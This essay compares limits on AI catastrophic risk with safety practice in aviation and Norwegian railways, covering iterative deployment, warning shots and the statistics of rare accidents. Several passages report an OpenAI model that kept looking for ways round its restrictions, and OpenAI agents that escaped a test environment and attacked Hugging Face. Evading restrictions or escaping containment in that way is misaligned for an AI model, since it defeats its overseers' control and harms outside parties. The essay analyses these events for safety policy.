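Suppose that an AI disaster would kill a billion people. One way to set a limit is to ask what yearly probability would give the same expected number of deaths as a familiar risk. Scheduled aviation killed 387 people in 2025, by ICAO's count, so the answer is:

387 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = about 1 in 2.6 million per year

The result depends on the figure used for comparison. More than 8,000 people a year died on French roads in the years around the Mont Blanc tunnel fire, and using that figure would allow a probability of about 1 in 125,000.

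We could also compare the risk to each person. At 78 deaths per billion passengers, someone who takes four flights a year has a 312 in a billion chance of dying in a crash that year. A disaster that killed one in eight of the world's eight billion people would expose everyone to the same risk if its yearly probability were eight times as high, or about 1 in 400,000. These standards differ by a factor of about 20, although each seems like a reasonable way to require the safety of ordinary transport.

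Many people would reject all of them. Counting expected deaths treats 387 deaths every year as equivalent to a tiny chance of losing a billion people at once, but societies recover from plane crashes and might take generations to recover from the larger disaster. Air passengers also choose to fly and benefit from it, while most of the people killed in an AI disaster would have had no say in building the system, though they might have shared in its benefits.

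For extinction, which would kill eight billion people, the aviation standard tightens to about 1 in 21 million a year. Bostrom argued that people should also count future generations, which multiplies the harm by an amount that depends on how much weight they give to the future. If they gave full weight to everyone who might ever live, the limit would be so low that almost any activity with a conceivable path to extinction would exceed it.

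In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote that some level of reliability is good enough for ordinary risks, but no level is good enough for existential ones, because an existential failure "cannot be tolerated even once". They measure reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.99 per cent is four. The aviation standard above comes to about 6.4 nines a year. If a catastrophe is equally likely at any time, each additional nine makes the average wait for it ten times longer, so going from three nines a year to four extends the wait from 1,000 years to 10,000.

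Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that no real system can reach zero risk, so developers cannot use their rule to decide when a system is safe enough to release. The rule is better read as a reason to keep adding nines of reliability after another industry would have stopped.

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate that risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from all causes, at one in six. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) replied that Ord was claiming knowledge he could not have. Bostrom answers this kind of objection by saying that people must still decide, and can only use their best estimate.

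The estimates exceed the limits by so much that their precision may not matter much. A risk of one in six over a century is about 1 in 550 a year. Even a much lower risk of 1 per cent over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, still some 260 times the aviation standard for a billion deaths. A sceptic who thinks AI already meets that standard would have to believe that the chance of such a disaster in the next hundred years is below about 1 in 26,000. That is also a precise claim about something that has never happened, and a few years of using AI without a disaster cannot support it.

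### What remains without the label

Most of the argument does not depend on the term "ultra-safe". If a system's failure could be irreversible or unacceptably harmful, its designers should look for the ways it could fail before they build it, and should have to show that they have dealt with them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal, called "affirmative safety", to adopt this principle from nuclear regulation. Developers would have to demonstrate that certain risks were below a preset limit, and regulators would not need to wait for evidence of harm.

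*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise argues that governments should discuss who pays for an AI disaster as soon as the risk is visible, though it concedes that the sources and likelihood of such disasters are less clear than in nuclear power. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) favors designs that eliminate a hazard over controls that someone has to maintain, and finds that AI research gives such designs too little attention. This is Leveson's approach, and it applies to new technologies as well as old ones.

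Other conclusions follow only if AI is classed as an ultra-safe system: that AI incidents have little to teach, that more rules would bring no benefit, and that AI companies should copy the rigid procedures of airlines. The failure of a weak system may reveal a fault that a stronger one would share. Because a catastrophe could not be undone, developers have an extra reason to look for such faults while the harm is still small.

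The argument also does not show that anyone knows how to establish safety beforehand. Yudkowsky concludes that a wise engineer would not try to build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an ideal in which developers release a system only when its catastrophic risks are negligible, then spend years testing and monitoring it before starting work on the next. That plan makes sense only if what developers learn from one system still holds for the next.

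## The view that AI is a young technology that can still learn from its failures

Many AI developers and researchers think the lessons from one AI system carry over to the next. They point out that, unlike ultra-safe systems, AI systems fail often, most of their failures do limited harm, and engineers can often find the cause.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one such failure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The lesson for developers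 of any predictive tool is to check that each input will be available when the tool has to make its prediction.

A repository cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The other 159 outnumber the 85 airline accidents that ICAO recorded that year, though the two lists use very different definitions.

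Public records show more clearly that AI failures can be fixed than that companies usually fix them. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined the response to 1,060 AI incidents. Developers changed the design in 112 cases, or about 11 per cent. Laws or company policies changed in 79, and companies withdrew a product, feature or dataset in 47. Even with no overlap, these cases make up only 22 per cent of the total, though public records probably miss some unannounced repairs.

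### Iterative deployment

The best-known argument for learning through release is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. It explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at any mental task, to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers who expect a leap can prepare only by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they seem. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release.

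OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the one before, and developers can make the next one safer by studying how people use and misuse the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. But OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The company says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only the tools the model had produced.

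OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a complete example of learning from failure. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and let staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Existing tests had not covered this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only cases that the company judged minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion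 in the following weeks.

OpenAI completed these steps of the accident-learning loop in far less time than the 22 years aviation needed for wind shear. But it judged its own repairs, and the replay tested them mostly against failures the company already knew about. Whatever it had learned from those first failures had not prevented a more serious one. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) recounts that, the day after the post appeared, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

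Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had objected to the 2025 post on other grounds. He thought it inclined the company to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Iterative deployment doesn't strictly require this, and in 2026 OpenAI paused its model without such evidence. But much of the evidence arrives only after people start using a system, so a company that relies on iterative deployment will often have to decide on the first release without that evidence.

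### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic about learning from failures, but their reasons have more to do with how organisations adopt technology. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main safety argument is that organisations try a system in minor roles before they trust it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They therefore doubt the well-known scenario in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so, because a system with so little common sense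 would fail long before anyone gave it that much power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Developers took more than two decades to improve them, because each round of testing on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the last. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise expanded faster, had worse results and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped determine which companies succeeded, though they compare only four, and Tesla's outcome was still open. Regulators can learn from failures too. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

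Learning from failures depends on tracing the harm to its source. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually find out what the car did, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. Neither the market nor regulators have corrected these algorithms as they have corrected unsafe cars. Some uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others social media.

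Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the doubt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor. Astronomers took the 2 per cent seriously and could measure the orbit years before any impact, but nobody has shown that AI researchers will get an equally clear answer in time.

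Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build *resilience*, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. This differs from Amalberti's resilient model. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the early internet as a precedent, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with rewards for people who reported flaws, automated testing and faster repairs, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this transition was painful, that AI's will not be smooth by default, and that governments have done too little to prepare.

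One hope behind this approach is that defenders will have AI too. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that this idea "came up short" in its first real test, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attacks on Hugging Face. This one case shows that access to AI is not enough to protect defenders, though it can't show how well they would do if they were prepared.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, describes where the two camps agree. Both accept that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything that people can, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Both also say that developers have not solved alignment, that tests often miss misalignment, and that the public should learn about safety incidents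 quickly.

Their picture of the normal period is already out of date. They expected AI before strong AGI to be unable to work on its own for long and did not expect it to make scientific discoveries independently before 2029. The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 was built for long independent work and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. That does not make it strong AGI, but the conditions under which both camps expected ordinary learning to work are changing faster than either predicted. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way.

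### How a warning shot is supposed to lead to action

Early failures could also persuade people to act. The forum post *Warning shots* argues that people tend to ignore a known risk while they enjoy immediate benefits and feel no harm, until a single event makes the danger feel real. It gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. With AI, a limited failure would have to convince the public and governments that a larger danger exists. They would then have to agree on a remedy and keep it in force after the shock had faded.

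The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have taken this idea further. They suggest that preventing small AI accidents might backfire, because without them the public may never support a ban on dangerous research, and that it might be better to let some happen and use them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this would work, or that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of an uncertain benefit. Companies could dismiss an accident that killed a few people as a technical glitch, while one that was nearly fatal to humanity might come too late. An AI that hid its intentions until it was powerful enough to act might give no warning at all. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also find it hard to use it as an argument for safety.

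Even if everyone believes the warning, competitors may keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model, and a simplified example shows why. Two companies are racing to build a powerful AI. The winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each company loses *D*.

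Payoff from winning: 100 − 0.1*D*

Payoff from losing: 0 − 0.1*D*

Winning is better than losing by 100, however large *D* is. A warning shot that convinces both companies that *D* is enormous therefore gives neither a reason to let the other win. The warning shot may even speed up the race. If each company thinks its own AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 10 per cent chance, winning is better by 100 + 0.05*D*, which increases with *D*.

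A warning shot can change the result if it leads governments to make the responsible company pay. In the original example, a penalty of 1,000 for causing the disaster would have an expected cost of 100, which cancels the advantage of winning. The penalty works only if the company would survive to pay it. The example also assumes that somebody will build the AI. If both companies could agree to stop, fear of a larger disaster would make doing so more attractive.

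The break-in at Hugging Face led to action within weeks, though people drew different lessons from it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that more than 40 companies and other organisations formed an alliance to develop open security tools, but describes it as mostly a lobbying effort. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said OpenAI should share far more about the incident so that others could learn from it. Klonick thought self-serving hype about a rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong remedies.

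### How quickly a risk map goes out of date

Safety science gives another reason not to treat AI like an airline. Ultra-safe industries depend on stable, standardised work, because they need time to map the risks, build barriers against them and train everyone in the same procedures. Amalberti estimated that a map of an industry's risks loses about 2 per cent of its relevance a year in nuclear power and about 20 per cent in medicine or software. If the loss compounds annually, the maps lose relevance as follows.

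| | Nuclear power | Medicine or software |
|---|---|---|
| Left after 1 year | 98% | 80% |
| Left after 5 years | 90% | 33% |
| Left after 10 years | 82% | 11% |
| Time to lose half | 34 years | 3 years |

If the loss is instead a fixed share of the original map, nuclear power still has 90 per cent of its map after five years, but medicine and software have none. By Amalberti's figures, even a new map covers at most 95 per cent of the risk, so a software company's map would cover about 31 per cent after five years of compound losses. He added that organisations rarely repeat the full exercise as often as they should because it costs so much.

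These rates are estimates, but Amalberti had some evidence for medicine. Shojania and colleagues searched for new findings that would change the conclusions of 100 reviews of medical treatments. On average, such a finding appeared after 5.5 years, and 7 per cent of the reviews were already out of date when published. If half of medical knowledge is out of date after 5.5 years, about 53 per cent is still current after five, more than the 33 per cent in the table. Treatment reviews differ from risk maps, so the figures need not match, but medicine's risk maps may go out of date more slowly than Amalberti thought.

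He concluded that medicine never completes the ten-year cycle of improvement that it copied from aviation, because the work changes before the cycle ends. He did not want to slow these changes, since new techniques often make patients safer. Keyhole surgery, for example, avoids large wounds and so reduces infections, which years of quality programmes had struggled to reduce.

Nobody has measured how quickly a risk map for AI goes out of date. The 20 per cent figure for software may be too low for companies that replace their main product several times a year, and in OpenAI's case a single new model exposed gaps in the existing tests. Aviation's slow, expensive methods would therefore suit AI badly. But such rapid change also makes it harder to learn from AI's failures, because the lessons may go out of date as quickly as the maps. General lessons, such as monitoring a whole task and not just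 its steps, should last longer than those about a particular model.

### Which safety model fits AI developers?

High-reliability organisations, such as fire services, expect surprises, so they seem a better match for AI developers than airlines do. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list what such organisations have in common: they put safety first, design and follow procedures carefully, build in redundancy, let people close to the work make decisions, train constantly (often in simulators), and encourage everyone to watch for trouble. They also learn by trial and error, but only to a limited degree.

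AI developers already do some of this. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, and it tests models in restricted environments, much as pilots train in simulators. Putting safety first is harder in a commercial race, and iterative deployment relies on trial and error much more than a high-reliability organisation would. The staff of an AI company may also face behaviour that no earlier model has shown, whereas a fire crew knows from experience how fires behave.

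Companies building the most advanced AI models are more like Amalberti's fishing skippers. They deliberately work where the hazards are least known because the rewards are greatest there. This would put them in his resilient safety model, where as many as one exposure in 100 ends in catastrophe. That model may describe how some developers work, but its catastrophe rate would be an alarming standard for a technology that could harm people far outside the company.

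The best safety model therefore depends on the task. The high-reliability model suits a company that tests and runs a new system. When AI becomes part of an ultra-safe industry, that industry's rules can apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that aviation has applied its existing safety standards to AI. A company might be able to combine different models by keeping experimental systems and the people who work on them well apart from its public services, though Amalberti doubted that one organisation could combine them.

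### Do small failures have the same causes as large ones?

The main objection to the young-technology view is that people can learn about large failures from small ones only if the two share causes. They can learn little about whether an AI would seize power from a predictive tool that copies doctors' diagnoses. OpenAI's accidental reversal of a reward is a more useful case, because the same mistake could happen in a much stronger system.

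Williams and Yampolskiy give a historical example that supports both sides. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers moved from simple controllers, such as thermostats, to adaptive ones that adjusted their own settings. Some of these ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. During the smooth periods, their data had varied too little to keep their settings accurate. Experience with thermostats could not have revealed this fault, because thermostats do not adapt. But the fault appeared only when a controller was running a real plant, so the designers could not have found it without real use.

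Suppose that 90 per cent of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from causes that also produce smaller failures, and that developers find and remove every one of them. A catastrophe becomes ten times less likely. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent over a century, it is about 260 times the aviation standard for a disaster that kills a billion people. Developers could meet that standard by learning from small failures alone only if shared causes accounted for about 99.6 per cent of the risk, and if they removed all of those causes without creating new risks.

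Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that many defences work whatever the cause. A well-protected power grid is harder to attack whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI acting against its developers' wishes. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it. According to the joint statement, *AI 2027* accepts that such controls help with weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The dispute is partly about whether defences improve as quickly as the systems they have to contain.

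The damage from early accidents must also stay limited while people learn. Amalberti thought that accidents in a technology's first years did little harm to outsiders because there were only a few prototypes. AI has spread much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study finding that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect people to adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, but acknowledge exceptions. For example, if one agent controlled almost every consumer device, a single failure could destroy data around the world.

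OpenAI restricted its new model to monitored internal use to limit the damage. That is a sensible precaution, but its models' escape in July 2026 shows that a test can cause harm outside the company.

### One technology in two classes

AI can belong to more than one of Rasmussen's classes of hazard. So can a single nuclear plant, which has minor injuries and could also have a meltdown. The makers of a chatbot can learn from its wrong answers after release, while the makers of a system that could disable a country's power supply need strong evidence of safety before release. The two systems may use the same underlying model.

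*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers when governments could relax a future ban on developing more advanced AI. It treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence for relaxing the ban, because a good record with existing systems would not show that stronger ones were safe. Incidents, however, would show that existing systems were still dangerous.

Some safety researchers reject the second class for AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* objects to discussing risks from hypothetical future inventions because this draws attention away from how real systems cause harm. It argues that AI is not too new for existing safety science, and that before disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people knew about the hazards and did not act. This history is a good reason to study how organisations handle what they already know, but a weaker reason to ignore dangers that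 have not yet occurred, since *Challenger*'s engineers also had to judge a kind of accident the shuttle had never had.

The boundary between the classes can move without any change in the model. If an agent ignores a restriction while it can reach only a test computer, its developers can learn from the failure. If they give the same agent control of a power grid, the same behaviour could cause a disaster.

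## Whether counts of accidents and incidents can measure a very safe system

A clean record doesn't show which side of that boundary a system is on, because a period without accidents may be luck. Even industries with decades of records have this problem. Elvik and Voll studied it using fifty years of data from Norwegian railways. They asked, as Amalberti had in 2001, whether a very safe system runs out of information about its own safety and whether the people who operate it lose interest in improving it.

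### One crash can change the answer

From 1962 to 2011 Norway had 23 fatal train accidents, which killed 81 people. These were collisions, derailments and crashes into fixed objects such as landslides. Elvik and Voll had to compile the list from statistics, annual reports and newspaper archives, because the published figures did not show how many people each accident killed. Fourteen of the accidents killed one person each, and seven killed between two and five. The other two, in 1975 and 2000, killed 27 and 19 people, more than half the total.

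Any measure based on deaths therefore depends on whether the chosen period includes one of those two crashes. From 1992 to 2011, 0.46 train passengers died per billion kilometres of travel. From 2002 to 2011, the rate was 0.07, and the crash in 2000 accounts for almost all of the difference. The rate for bus passengers from 2002 to 2011 was 0.29, so the train looks about four times as safe as the bus by its ten-year rate but more dangerous by its twenty-year rate.

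Counting accidents instead of deaths removes some of this noise. Elvik and Voll also used all fifty years to estimate the current risk, a method they took from the transport statistician Andrew Evans. They fitted this formula to the data:

expected accidents = α × train-kilometres × e^(β*t*)

Here *t* is time, α sets the general level of risk and β is the rate at which the risk changes. The best fit was a fall of about 4.4 per cent a year. For 2011, it gave 3.7 fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres. Norwegian trains ran 46.3 million kilometres that year, so:

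3.7 × 0.0463 = 0.171 expected fatal accidents

That is about one fatal accident every six years. Converting this rate into deaths requires an estimate of how many people a typical fatal accident kills. Three reasonable methods gave 1.9, 3.5 and 5.9, so the expected number of deaths in 2011 ranged from 0.33 to 1.01.

The trend is also uncertain. Given the standard error of β, the risk could be falling by anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent a year. It would take about 70 years to halve at 1 per cent, and nine at 8 per cent. The record therefore fits both a railway that has almost stopped improving, as Amalberti would expect, and one that is improving quickly. The formula also assumes a steady rate of change, so the fitted curve would have kept falling even if progress had stopped in 2005.

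### What a clean decade shows

If the true rate is 0.171 fatal accidents a year and neither traffic nor risk changes, we would expect 1.71 fatal accidents over ten years. If accidents happen independently, the chance of having none in that time is e^(−1.71), or about 18 per cent. If the railway were twice as safe, we would expect 0.855 accidents, and the chance of having none would be about 43 per cent.

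| Years without a fatal accident | Chance at the 2011 rate | Chance at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 65% |
| 10 | 18% | 43% |
| 17.5 | 5% | 22% |
| 35 | 0.2% | 5% |

A decade without an accident does little to distinguish the two railways. Someone who initially thought the two rates were equally likely should, after that decade, put the probability of the lower rate at about 70 per cent.

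Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, it would take about 17.5 years without a fatal accident on Norway's railway to reject the 2011 rate. Even if the risk had halved, the railway would have only a 22 per cent chance of going that long without one, so the improvement would usually go unproved.

A single accident is equally weak evidence of the rate. In October 2024 a passenger train hit a landslide at Finneidfjord in northern Norway and derailed, killing the driver. At the 2011 rate, about one year in six would include a fatal accident even if the risk had not risen. Elvik and Voll had noticed that crashes into fixed objects seemed to be increasing, perhaps because of wetter weather, but the trend was not statistically significant. Investigators could still learn about causes from the accident. The Norwegian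 Safety Investigation Authority (2026) made three safety recommendations and drew a lesson about how staff on a train communicate in an emergency.

Pooling the records of many railways gives a clearer trend. In *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways*, Evans combined data from the European Union, Norway and Switzerland. He estimated about six fatal collisions and derailments for 2009, and a fall in the rate of 6.3 per cent a year since 1990, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.9 to 8.7. This is strong evidence that European railways as a whole had kept improving, but it cannot show whether Norway's had, because the European average could fall while the rate in one small country stayed the same.

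### The rule of three

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. The rule works for more than 30 trials. The 3 comes from the same calculation as the 17.5 years. When we expect three events, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent.

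In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson give the example of a hospital that stops using heart monitors for low-risk patients and sees no harm in the first 100. The risk of harm could still be as high as 3 per cent.

Under the rule, an operator needs three million exposures without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below one in a million per exposure. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would take about eight years to fly that many. It would take 82 years to show that it met the limit of one in ten million that Amalberti set in 2001, and would replace its aircraft and staff more than once in that time.

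A manager who treats the upper limit as the most likely value will be too pessimistic. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, which gives 0.4 per cent for the hospital. But they draw too strong a conclusion from the formula in another example. Nationally, 1 in 100 sepsis deaths is preventable, and a hospital that changes its treatment has no preventable deaths in a study of 50 patients. Their formula gives a risk of 0.8 per cent, and they conclude that the change made patients safer. However, even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 100, the hospital would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no preventable deaths.

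*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine a clean record with whatever else they know about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For Norwegian railways, some of that knowledge comes from the fifty-year trend. A new technology has no such trend, so estimates of its risk depend much more on the clean record itself or on someone's judgement.

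### Six times as many reports

Norwegian railways introduced incident reporting in the mid-1990s. Staff report everything from trains that pass red signals to cracked windows and trains that stop before every carriage has reached the platform. The number of reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011, while traffic grew by only 18 per cent. Elvik and Voll considered three explanations:

- There was more danger. Barriers were failing more often, so accidents should have increased too, perhaps after a delay.
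- There was more vigilance. Staff were noticing hazards earlier and dealing with them, so accidents should have become rarer.
- There was more reporting. Staff were writing down problems that they had always dealt with, so the number of accidents need not have changed.

They tried to decide between these by dividing the number of accidents by the number of reports. In 2002 there was one accident for every 78 reports, and in 2011 one for every 457. The ratio fell steeply until 2007, which they took as a sign that staff were controlling hazards better. After that it stopped falling and may have risen slightly, which could mean that more hazards were turning into accidents. But the period was short, and the number of accidents from 2006 to 2009 may have been low by chance, so they called the evidence inconclusive.

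The test also has a more basic weakness, which is that the ratio of accidents to reports was lower in 2011 than in 2002 only because there were more reports. There were 35 accidents in both years. The ratio would have fallen in the same way if staff had only filled in more forms. The drop to 12 accidents in 2007 gives some support to the vigilance explanation, but accidents had also jumped to 78 in 2003. The figures do not suggest that danger grew sixfold, but they cannot distinguish greater vigilance from more reporting.

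Norway's railway regulator, Statens jernbanetilsyn, had better evidence because it knew how the reports came in. In its annual report for 2011, it said that reported incidents had risen by about 70 per cent in a single year, both because some types of incident had become more common and because companies were paying more attention to reporting, as it had urged them to do. Its *Sikkerhetsrapport 2015* (2016) attributed the rise mainly to better reporting of technical faults.

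Changes in reporting affected the accident figures too, and they account for at least part of the rise at the end of the series, from 20 accidents in 2010 to 35 in 2011. The regulator, called the Norwegian NSA in its English report, explained that companies had reported more cases in which a train tore down an overhead power line and disrupted traffic for at least six hours.

Staff are less likely to overlook serious incidents than minor ones, so the number of serious incidents provides a rough check on the growth in total reports. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Annual report 2011* lists 127 serious incidents in 2004, 146 in 2011, and from 101 to 219 a year in between. Serious incidents did not grow the way total reports did, so most of the additional reports probably concerned minor problems.

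This difficulty remains today. Statens jernbanetilsyn's *Årsrapport 2025* gives 30,026 reports for 2023 and 37,247 for 2025, including trams and the Oslo metro. Over the same period, accidents and serious incidents involving trains fell from 888 to 846. Even the direction of a trend can depend on which reports the regulator excludes. The total number of reports rose by about 1,500 from 2014 to 2015, but the number left after the regulator removed duplicates, collisions with animals and suicides fell by about 650.

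### Signals passed at danger

A total that combines cracked windows with missed red signals is hard to interpret. A count of a single type of dangerous event might be clearer. One such event is a "signal passed at danger", the railway term for a train going past a signal that tells it to stop. Norway had almost 700 of these a year from 2006 to 2011.

| What happened | Average per year | Danger |
|---|---|---|
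| A faulty signal turned red although the track was clear | 574 | None |
| A traffic manager changed the signal too late for the train to stop | 28 | Usually low |
| The train passed a signal that was correctly red | 90 | Possible collision |

More than four fifths of the events could not have led to a collision. Even among the 90 in the last row, many involved trains moving slowly in a shunting yard with no passengers aboard. If engineers repaired half of the faulty signals, the total would fall by about 40 per cent, but the risk of a collision would hardly change.

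The remaining events rarely lead to an accident, because passenger trains on electric lines have several barriers against collision. The signal turns red automatically when a train enters the section of track ahead. Before a train leaves a station, the driver and the conductor both check the signal. Traffic managers watch every train from a control room. If a train still approaches a red signal too fast, automatic train control applies the brakes. As a last resort, a traffic manager can telephone the driver or cut off the power.

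Statens havarikommisjon for transport's *Temarapport om passhendelser* (2013), a study of trains passing red signals by the national accident investigators, lists a case at Koppang in December 2009 in which one train hit the side of another. Elvik and Voll therefore overstated the record slightly when they wrote that thousands of trains had passed red signals since 2000 without a collision. One collision in thousands of events is still a very good record, but a count of one is a poor guide to how likely the next collision is.

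### How drivers adapt to reliable barriers

Reliable barriers can also change how people behave. A Norwegian train may pass more than a hundred green signals on a clear route of over 100 kilometres. Its driver comes to expect green and may react too late to stop at a red one. Usually the driver notices the mistake, stops the train, and nothing else happens. Elvik and Voll thought drivers could learn from such incidents that passing a red signal has no serious consequences.

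Some drivers also rely on automatic train control (ATC) to brake for them. The system uses an approach signal, 800 to 1,000 metres before the main one, to warn that the main signal is red. If the train is going too fast to stop in time, the system applies the brakes. One driver told the researchers Phillips and Sagberg in 2010 that "you are not always so worried when ATC sounds", because drivers sometimes use the system to stop the train. Drivers now call this "ATC-behaviour".

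This complicates Amalberti's claim that small errors help people judge how well they are coping. If the train corrects a driver's mistake, the driver may learn only that the mistake did not matter.

The evidence for adaptation comes mostly from interviews, and Elvik and Voll did not measure how common it is or whether it causes accidents. Barriers can be worth having even when people rely on them too much. Suppose automatic control stops 99 of every 100 trains that would otherwise run past a red signal, but drivers brake too late twice as often because they trust it. The number of trains that get past the signal still falls by a factor of 50. European data also suggest that the benefits of barriers outweigh the harm from relying on them too much. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that the share of serious train accidents caused by passing red signals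 fell from 40 per cent in the 1990s to 21 per cent after 2010. Evans, whose analysis it describes, attributes the fall to the spread of train protection systems.

Adaptation is most dangerous when the barrier fails without warning. Elvik and Voll thought that automatic train control would probably fail only if a train's brakes were defective. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes such an accident. In March 2024 a freight train left Bergen with brakes working only on the locomotive, because the driver and a terminal worker had forgotten to reopen the brake pipe to the wagons after dealing with a fault. The driver tested the brakes on the way, but they seemed normal because the train was climbing. It passed a red signal at Arna station at about 75 kilometres an hour. The points diverted it from the main track, and it hit a buffer stop and came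 to rest in the mouth of a tunnel. A passenger train with about 170 people aboard was inside the tunnel. A record of hundreds of trains stopping safely after passing a red signal would have revealed little about this risk.

People may also abandon a barrier that never seems to be needed. In March 2010 an operator at the Alnabru freight yard in Oslo released the track brakes holding a set of empty container wagons, which rolled down to the harbour. The rules required staff to apply a parking brake to any train left for more than four hours. The yard had gone almost forty years without a serious accident, and investigators found that nobody there knew this rule or had ever followed it.

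The rule itself carried some risk. In 1993 a driver forgot to release the parking brake on a heavy locomotive and drove about ten kilometres before he noticed smoke. When he got out and released the brake, the locomotive rolled away and hit a local train, killing several people. So a count of how often staff applied the brake would not have been a simple measure of safety either.

### What better measures would settle

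Automatic detection could show whether more reports mean more danger. Suppose equipment on the track records every train that passes a signal that is correctly showing red. In one year it records 100 cases, and staff report 40 of them. If staff report 80 the next year and the equipment again records 100, only the reporting has changed. If it records 200, the number of cases has doubled and staff are still reporting 40% of them. Airlines' flight recorders offer a similar check on pilots' reports.

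The same equipment could measure adaptation. If it logged every time automatic control had to brake a train, the railway could see whether drivers were leaving braking to the system more often, even while collisions stayed at zero. The log would also provide enough events to detect a change. If the number of red signals that drivers mistakenly pass falls from 90 a year to 45, chance is an unlikely explanation after just one year, whereas a halving of fatal accidents could take decades to show.

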